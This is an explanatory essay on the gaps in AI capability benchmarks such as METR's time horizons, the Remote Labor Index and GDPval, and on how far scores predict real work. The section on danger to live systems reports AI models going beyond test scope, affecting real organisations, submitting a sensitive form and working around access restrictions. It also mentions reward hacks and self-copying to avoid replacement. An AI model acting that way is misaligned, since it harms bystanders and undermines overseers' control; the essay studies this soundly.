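# What AI capability evaluations leave out, and why it matters for safety

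## What does a capability evaluation measure, and what does it mean to leave a task out?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when it tries. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, checks the results against a scoring rule and reports the share the system got right. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems. Many benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, but many recent ones test agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools (running code, searching the web, editing files) to complete a task.

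Developers quote the scores when they release and advertise models. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the scores are also used in procurement guidelines and public policy. They can have legal consequences in the European Union. Reuel notes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses "systemic risk", and developers of such models face much heavier obligations. Leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which are rules that link measured capabilities to required safeguards. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one threshold in Anthropic's framework is met when overall AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest earlier sustained rate and the automation of AI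 research plausibly explains the speed-up.

### From a task to a score

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI agents mainly on software work. In one task, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this task would take a skilled person 56 minutes.

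Every METR task has written instructions, a field for the answer, and a scorer that determines success or failure, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The scorer is a program, so grading involves no human judgment. This automatic scoring lets METR grade about a thousand runs for each model.

A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results to the model. The agent might open the example files, draft a script, run it, hit an error and try again. It continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

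METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved in evaluating a model. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run every task in a larger test set six times, since the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Afterwards they look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent satisfied the scorer without doing the job, and human reviewers settle the doubtful cases. The process takes at least one to two weeks and involves a fair amount of human judgment, even when scoring is automatic.

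METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a numerical score, it sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. An agent that scores just under the threshold fails, just as one that never started does. Many tasks are variants of each other, so when averaging results, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as three.

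### The time horizon

An average pass rate is hard to interpret because adding easy tasks can raise it. METR therefore converts its results into a time horizon, which is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's human time. If three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, its human time is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. If a fourth engineer fails, METR leaves that attempt out of the calculation. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no valid human times and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

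Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each agent's passes and failures. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. Take an agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 1:

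| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. The fourfold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In practice, the evaluator starts with the observed passes and failures and looks for the h and β that fit them best.

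In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models have since outgrown the tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new round of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

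A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than humans do. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the project. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

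The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler's forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected one modelling mistake. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

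### Ability, tendency and help

A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its tendencies, or propensities, are what it is likely to do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. For example, a model may know how to guide someone through developing a bioweapon and still refuse to do it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, and reports that general capability and safe behaviour are largely decoupled, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

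Test scores don't separate a model's ability from its tendencies. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half of them to abandoning the task too early. We can't tell from the pass rate whether o1 gave up because it lacked the ability or because it had a bad habit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the more general point that a model with enough ability can still fail because its tendencies distort its decisions.

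Evaluators can therefore learn more about an agent's ability from a pass than from a failure. An agent that completes a task without cheating is able to do it, but one that fails may lack the ability, persistence, or a suitable scaffold. This makes safety evaluation harder, because evaluators often want to show that a model *cannot* do something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

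How much a system helps a person is separate from what it can do alone. A model might save an expert weeks of work on parts of a project that it could not finish itself. It might also add little to a project it could finish, if the person would have managed without it. Researchers measure this help with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the related question of how much AI speeds up research inside one company. Newsroom America reports its answer as possibly a factor of two. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

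### The gap between the test and the claim

No test contains every task that its readers care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, describes the items in any benchmark as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible items. An exclusion is a kind of task in the larger set that is missing from the sample.

What an evaluation leaves out therefore depends on what people claim its score shows. Reuel gives the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It leaves out very little as a measure of how well a model answers such questions. But Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.5's score of 87% as evidence of "graduate level reasoning", a broader claim that also covers how history graduate students reason and how chemists decide which experiment to run next, neither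 of which GPQA tests.

Evaluations sometimes leave a task out because of a written rule. METR wants its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Persuading a reluctant client to accept a later deadline would fail that rule, no matter how much METR could spend on building tasks. METR acknowledges that this is a limitation, because most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score.

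In other cases no rule mentions the task, but the test's format makes it impossible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss questionnaires that describe a situation to a model and ask how it would act. In their example, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. The model can answer yes or no, but it cannot copy anything because the test has no file system. It also cannot miss the relevant email among a hundred others, because the question states the facts outright. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young aim this criticism at tests of tendency, but it applies equally to multiple-choice tests of ability.

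Other tasks would fit the rules and the format, but nobody has built them. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a search through about 70,000 benchmark examples that found many for some facets of a skill and very few for others. Writing more tasks fills this kind of gap, but not one caused by a rule or a format.

It is not always obvious which case applies. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists for developers to assess. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The questions came from only six benchmarks, all of them question-and-answer sets, a format in which a model has no way to replicate itself. The finding therefore doesn't show that nobody has built such tasks, although *Measurement Without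 Validity* (2026) repeats it as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Agent tests that bear on AI development do exist, including seven eight-hour machine-learning research tasks in METR's suite.

### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity, a term psychologists developed for tests of people, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can lack construct validity because it measures something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that accuracy scores on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, rank models in an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks, which suggests that BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning.

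A test can also fail by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. They advise benchmark authors to state which parts of an ability they have left out. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

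External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A benchmark might accurately measure coding on tidy, self-contained problems and still mislead a manager whose programmers work in a large, old codebase. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons by converting scores from a different index, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but only a very large conversion error could explain the whole difference.

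Capability evaluations routinely leave out four kinds of task: those that involve several parties (people or AI agents), those whose results take months to appear, those that require action in the physical world, and those that involve influencing real people. The Code of Practice list that Prandi and colleagues used includes related concerns: persuasion and manipulation, control of physical systems, long-horizon planning, and collusion and conflict between AI systems.

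## Which tasks do evaluations leave out, and for what reasons?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains unusually full written rules for excluding tasks. The index is a benchmark meant to measure how much remote work AI agents can automate. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animating a pair of earbuds, planning the furniture for an apartment or building a browser game. The agent receives a brief and accompanying files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

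### From 64 kinds of work to 23

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories that Upwork, a freelance marketplace, uses to sort its jobs. They hired freelancers only from categories that met nine requirements:

| Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| No physical labour | Local photography |
| A project with an end | Open-ended contractor roles |
| One person can do it alone | Work that needs a team |
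| No contact with the client | Tutoring |
| No contact with the client's live services | Testing a client's website |
| No scraping without permission | Collecting data from sites that forbid bots |
| Evaluators can judge it on the spot | Search engine optimisation |
| Not on a list of unwanted categories | Content writing, some legal work |
| Evaluators can view it in a web browser | Desktop applications |

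Search engine optimisation means changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. The effect can take weeks or months to appear, so an evaluator may not be able to check it straight away. A project that takes a long time to check still meets the requirement if the evaluator can start straight away.

The requirements removed 18 categories, including coaching, recruitment, project management, customer service, performing arts and two of the four legal categories. Mazeika and colleagues give the number left as 43 in their main text and 45 in an appendix, and subtracting the 18 named categories from 64 gives 46, but these differences are too small to matter much.

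The finished benchmark covers only 23 categories, and no rule about categories explains this second loss. Mazeika and colleagues advertised in every eligible category and collected 550 projects from freelancers, but kept only 207 after checking for missing information, unusable file formats and other defects. The rest of the benchmark came from elsewhere. Accounting, civil engineering and telemarketing were all eligible, but none appears in the final benchmark's list of categories.

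The 18 excluded categories also include digital marketing, brand strategy and public relations, and the writing of sales copy. Mazeika and colleagues don't say which requirement each category failed. Digital marketing probably failed because its results take time. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would reveal little. They dropped "related categories" for the same reason, presumably including sales copy. But AI can have "solved" sales copy only in the sense that the text reads well. Nobody could have judged on the spot whether it sells anything.

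Some advertising tasks remained in the evaluation as design work. One project asked for two Halloween-themed Facebook ads for a sale, and an agent called Manus completed it successfully. The evaluators compared its ads with a designer's, but they had no way to know which ads would bring in more orders.

The rules also affect how agents do the remaining projects. The standard instructions told agents not to ask questions, whereas a human freelancer with an unclear brief would write to the client. Mazeika and colleagues therefore made sure each brief was complete before an agent saw it. They acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

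### METR's tasks and GDPval

METR's suite starts from software work instead of a marketplace, but Kwa and colleagues describe similar gaps, listing five ways their tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents, so the agent never has to cooperate, compete or predict what others will do. Few tasks require it to ration a scarce resource. A single mistake rarely carries a heavy penalty, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

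The tasks also require little knowledge of a particular workplace. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer may remember similar bugs, know where to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A METR task can't depend on much of this knowledge because it has to make sense to a competent outsider.

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, takes its tasks from a wider range of jobs. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital. They had a language model, GPT-4o, decide which tasks were digital, and weighted each task by its importance, relevance and frequency when calculating this share. This gave 44 occupations.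 Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request and a finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet.

GDPval leaves out physical work, even though an occupation can pass the 60% test and still involve a lot of it. It also excludes tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down, and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The remaining tasks can be a narrow part of a job. In nursing, they cover real work, but only the work that produces a document. A nursing professional whom Patwardhan and colleagues quote praised the healthcare tasks for requiring attention to the physician's words, clinical accuracy and professional formatting.

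GDPval tasks are also one-shot, meaning the agent gets the full context at the start and submits its work once. To test how much the full context helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Leaving out the work of figuring out context therefore made the test easier for at least one model.

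All three benchmarks leave out physical action and dealings with other people. Only the Remote Labor Index explicitly excludes tasks whose results take time to appear, but the other two have no way to include them, because METR's scorer works on what the agent leaves behind at the end of a run and GDPval's graders compare finished files. None of the three has a rule specifically about influencing people, but their rules on clients, communication and waiting exclude such tasks.

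### An audit of 43 benchmarks

Three benchmarks could be unrepresentative. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market.

The researchers used O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each of 1,016 occupations. From it they built two classifications of work, one by field, such as management or law, and one by activity, such as getting information or coordinating with others. They had GPT-5 assign each of 10,288 sampled benchmark tasks to every field and activity it involved, then compared the results with employment and pay in each field.

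Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, although this field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields had very little coverage despite consisting mostly of work on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The need for physical work does not explain these gaps. A manager's work is largely digital, but Wang and colleagues point out that its goals are ambiguous and that checking it can depend on events much later. The benchmarks also concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They barely covered interacting with others, which is part of nearly every occupation. Only two of the 43 benchmarks were mainly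 about social behaviour, and only two were about physical work.

The weakest part of the method is its use of a language model to sort tasks. In their main text, Wang and colleagues report agreement of about 90% when two annotators checked a sample of 90 tasks. Their appendix describes a different check, in which three annotators reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreement was 92–93%. In the appendix's check, the annotators judged whether GPT-5's answer was appropriate, and it is easier to agree with a given answer than to reach the same one independently. Some tasks also have no single right category, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

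An error rate of 8–10% is too low to explain why computing dominates the count. It could easily distort the figure for law, though, because 0.3% of the 19,179 examples is only about 58. The count is reliable enough to conclude that law has almost no coverage, but not that it has a fifth as much as management.

The percentages also depend on how Wang and colleagues drew the sample. They stopped adding tasks from a benchmark once further tasks covered few new fields or activities, so most large benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks each. Sotopia, a test of social intelligence, makes up about 5% of the 72,342 tasks but 3% of the sample. The Remote Labor Index contributed only nine tasks, because most of its projects are private.

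The audit understates how well some neglected fields are covered because it leaves out single-step tests such as exam questions, which Wang and colleagues say are plentiful in many of those fields. It also overstates coverage in places, since it counts a task towards a field no matter how simplified the task is, with "Pick up trash" counting as physical work.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that people build benchmarks where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. The audit didn't test this explanation, since it examined the tasks and not the people who chose them. Developers might also favour programming because it is useful in many other fields, as Wang and colleagues note. But the written rules of the Remote Labor Index and METR's account of its own suite support the idea that convenience is a large part of the reason.

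### Scoring and repetition

Evaluation builders who want automatic scoring choose tasks with a definite end state, which excludes most work where people disagree about what counts as good. A program can check whether a script converts a file correctly, but it can't easily check whether a reply to an angry customer struck the right tone.

Using human graders loosens this restriction. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement, which let them include architecture, animation and music. Graders still needed a file to examine, and had about 20 minutes to examine it. A coaching session produces no file, and the files from a marketing campaign don't show whether it worked.

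Evaluators also run each task several times, and the runs are comparable only if they all start from the same point. This is simple on a sealed computer that software can reset, but much harder when a task involves people. A client who has already refused seven requests for a later deadline will remember those requests when the eighth arrives. Live websites also change between runs, sometimes because of what the previous agent did. Tasks with slow results pose a different problem, because if scoring takes six months, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the first score arrives.

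### The cost of human comparison

A score is more informative when readers know how well people do on the same tasks, but human attempts are expensive to collect. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

Cost is one reason METR's tasks rarely punish single mistakes. Only successful attempts count towards the estimate of a task's human time, but failed attempts cost money too. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At that rate, an eight-hour task needs about two attempts, or up to 16 paid hours, for each usable time. If a single mistake could ruin an attempt and only one person in ten succeeded, each usable time would take up to 80 paid hours.

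Expert grading can be slow and expensive. For the 220 GDPval tasks with published results, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled three answers from each model and had three experts grade each answer. That required 1,980 comparisons per model, which averaged more than an hour each. If the experts looked at one model at a time, grading each model would take roughly a year of full-time work. OpenAI built an automated grader to save money. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute.

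The Remote Labor Index used a cheaper source of human work. The average project cost $633 to commission, but Mazeika and colleagues mostly bought old samples from freelancers, at an average price of $41. This is a clever way to get realistic projects, but freelancers can only sell work that exists as files and that they have the right to sell. A past negotiation with a supplier, for example, would be hard to buy this way, and it would be even harder to have an AI agent redo it.

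### Consent and privacy

Real work often contains other people's personal data, so evaluations leave some tasks out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most legal work for this reason. In the projects they kept, they blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. Such changes work for a floor plan, which is just as hard to draw for a fictional client, but less well for an immigration case or a dispute between colleagues, where personal details often make the task difficult.

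Patwardhan and colleagues likewise exclude tasks that need personal data. Publishing a benchmark makes the problem worse, because an evaluator who has permission to use a document privately may not have permission to release it. Tasks involving live people also raise the issue of consent, because someone who receives a sales call from an AI agent as part of a test hasn't necessarily agreed to take part.

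### Danger to live systems

The Remote Labor Index bars agents from clients' live services, so a mistake during the benchmark can't break a real shop's website. In 2026, several organisations came to a similar position after letting agents use the open internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Evaluators deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in the institute's cyber tests, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and its actions affected real people and organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in these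 tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder cases from the company's own work, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around access restrictions, among other things. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

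OpenAI made a related change later in October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and internal evaluation of frontier models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the change followed a series of incidents. Frontier training was still running without live internet access on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*.

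These restrictions apply to research and testing inside the companies, and OpenAI says its research settings differ from those in which people use its released models. Customers can still send an agent to live websites, while the developer's own evaluators have to test it on something else. Evaluators can use an offline copy of a website to test whether an agent can fill in a form, but the copy has no staff to read the form and act on it.

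The restrictions are still reasonable, because bystanders had not agreed to take part in a test and the evaluators could not always predict what an agent would do. But the incidents produced information that a sealed test might not have, since an agent can affect outsiders only if it can reach them.

### Choosing tasks by difficulty

Benchmark builders have a reason to drop tasks that every model passes or every model fails, because those tasks can't separate a better model from a worse one. The Remote Labor Index dropped content writing because it was too easy. Kwa and colleagues note that two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer.

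Most of METR's longer tasks need no vision, because models were better at handling text. METR also removed some very short tasks that more than one person had failed, cutting a preliminary set from 71 tasks to 66.

This kind of selection makes it hard to treat a score as the share of real work an agent can do. Suppose an agent can complete 5% of the projects in a benchmark's chosen categories and 65% of writing projects. If writing made up a fifth of the market and the chosen categories made up the rest, the agent could do 17% of the work, more than three times its benchmark score. Leaving out client contact could make the score too high, if agents are bad at it. The Remote Labor Index leaves out both writing and client contact, so we can't tell from its rules alone whether its scores are too high or too low for remote work as a whole.

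### The case for leaving tasks out

The best argument for these exclusions is that standard tasks make results comparable. If two agents receive the same brief and files, and the same rule determines success, a difference in their scores probably comes from the agents. If each agent also talks to a client, the difference might come from the clients. Evaluators could average over many clients, but this would multiply the cost.

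Comparisons over time depend even more on tasks staying the same. Kwa and colleagues measured models released between 2019 and 2025 on one collection of tasks. They could give GPT-2 the same problems as a model released six years later because the problems had not changed. A human client would have changed over that time, and few clients would have been willing to work with a model as limited as GPT-2.

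Judgements are noisy even under tight control. The GDPval experts agreed only 71% of the time, even though they were looking at fixed files with full instructions. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94% of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues say the agents' work often contained glaring errors and expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Adding live clients and delayed results to tasks like these would make small differences between models very hard to detect.

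This argument justifies comparing models on the tasks in the benchmark, but not treating the score as a measure of performance in an occupation or in remote work generally. Even the ranking of models may not hold for that wider work, because two agents that produce equally good spreadsheets could differ greatly in how well they get missing information from a busy client. Kwa and colleagues accept that accurate forecasts may require benchmarks built to avoid these limitations.

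Comparability does not explain every omission either. Content writing would have fitted the format of the Remote Labor Index, as would much of accounting and civil engineering, which no rule excluded. Many management and legal tasks end in a document that evaluators could pay an expert to grade in the same way as GDPval's reports.

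## Do scores on tested tasks predict performance on untested ones?

Suppose a benchmark covers a share c of some kind of work, and an agent succeeds at a share p of the benchmark's tasks. Its success rate on the work as a whole is

overall success = cp + (1 − c)q

where q is its success rate on the tasks the benchmark leaves out. Without any evidence about q, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall success lies between cp and cp + (1 − c).

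The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on Upwork. If each kind counts equally, the covered share c is 23/64, or 36%, and an agent with a perfect score could do anywhere from 36% to 100% of the work. The top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is 15.8%, so the top agent could do anywhere from 6% to 70% of the work. In October 2025 the top score was 2.5%, and the range was 1% to 65%. The top score has risen sixfold since then, but the upper limit has risen by only five points because it depends mostly on how much work the benchmark leaves out.

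Equal weighting is only an assumption, and some categories surely involve far more jobs and money than others. A perfect score would guarantee that an agent could do at least 60% of the work by value if the 23 tested categories made up 60% of client spending, but only 15% if they made up 15%. Prices also vary within the benchmark. The average project cost $633 but the median was $200, so an agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would score 50% and earn at most about a sixth of the money. The calculation also treats each tested category as fully tested, even though the benchmark never requires an agent to ask a client questions.

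Tested and untested tasks are often parts of the same piece of work, but the formula assumes they are separate. Epoch AI, a research group, gave the example of email in a 2025 article. Most emails take less than an hour to write and models write them fluently, yet people still write their own. To answer a message about a possible job, a model would need to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. When work has both a tested part and an untested part, the score on the tested part is only an upper limit on how much of the whole a model can do. An agent that drafts 80% of replies well could handle anywhere from none to 80% of the emails.

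### Correlation between benchmarks

These ranges are wide because they assume nothing about q. If models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others, a score is also evidence about the tasks the benchmark omits.

Forecasters already rely on this idea. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam converted into time horizons, merges many benchmarks into one scale, and that makes sense only if their scores tend to rise together. The Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons allow a small check, since they test very different work and have some models in common:

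| Model | 50% time horizon | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.67% (4 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 3.75% (9 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 4.17% (10 projects) |

The first two horizons are METR's figures, and the third comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them differ. Opus 4.6 had a horizon about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's and completed one more project. The horizons are also imprecise. METR's January 2026 note gives Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

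Correlations across models can also mislead because newer models usually have more computing power and better training behind them. Scores on almost any two benchmarks will therefore rise together over several years of releases. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in the same way as children grow, but shoe size is a poor guide to reading ability among children of the same age. Correlations among models of the same generation would be more useful for predicting how a new model will do on untested work.

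Even a strong correlation would mostly help rank models. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a model with a higher benchmark score is probably better at the underlying ability, but that the score can't show how much better. A small difference in score could mean a large difference in ability, or the reverse. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but a safety threshold usually requires knowing how capable a model is.

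### Similar trends, different levels

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons generally grew at rates similar to METR's original software trend, which doubled about every seven months, but their lengths differed widely. According to METR's January 2026 note, horizons in mathematics were close to those for software, but those for visual computer use, where an agent works by looking at a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR cites poor perception as one reason. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon on software would have one of one to three minutes on visual computer use.

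If two abilities improve at the same rate, the weaker one trails the stronger by a fixed length of time. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, which take three to four years at seven months each. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be 19 to 24 months. An evaluator who trusted the shared trend could use the software score to predict roughly when models would reach a given level at computer use. The prediction would fail if progress in computer use slowed down, and the evaluator couldn't detect the slowdown from a model's software score alone.

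The ratio comes from 2025 models and may have changed since, but computer use was still a weakness in 2026. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's later update on the Remote Labor Index, describes it as the area where agents are still weakest.

Levels can differ by even more than this. Epoch AI relates Tamay Besiroglu's argument that researchers measuring time horizons on chess would have credited computers of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but those computers clearly could do almost nothing else that takes a person a day.

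A time horizon may not exist for some kinds of work, because the method assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates did not fall as human time rose. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones, such as digital art, in minutes. METR notes a similar result from OpenAI on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model with a given time horizon on software tasks can do any remote job of the same length.

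### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by scoring tasks for "messiness". They listed 16 features that are common in real work and likely to affect AI performance, and gave each task one point for every feature it had. Epoch AI's two examples are scoring that is not purely automatic and an environment that changes during the task.

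Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but their success on both rose at similar rates over time. This is some of the best evidence that benchmark trends carry over to other work. If this pattern holds generally, a forecaster could assume a lower starting level for messy work and apply the same growth rate.

This evidence is limited because every task came from METR's own suite, and METR says none involved a back-and-forth with a person. The comparison covered only tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones, so it can't show that the trend continues for projects that depend on what a colleague remembers or how a client feels.

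Naam presents evidence that scores on tested tasks may not predict performance on untested ones. By converting benchmark scores, he estimates that the best models will have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, meaning they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. This is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict, so the two differ in growth rate as well as level.

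Four months is a short period, and staff may have changed what they asked for. As models improve, people tend to give them harder requests, even when the requests are no longer than before, which would slow the growth of a horizon measured on real use. Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. METR's fixed tasks avoid these problems but leave out the messiness of real work, so we can't tell from either set of figures how fast models are improving at messy work.

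### Passing the tests and doing the job

A more direct way to find out what a score misses is to have both a program and a person grade the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for code. A randomised trial had found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks were about that long. METR suspected that automatic scoring explained part of the gap between the trial result and the time horizon.

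METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects in the trial. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and a program checked its code against the original developer's tests, which the agent could not see. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human's solution online.

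The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found that all of them, including the four that had passed every test, needed substantial extra work before the project could accept them.

| Problem | 4 solutions that passed the tests | 11 solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
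| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
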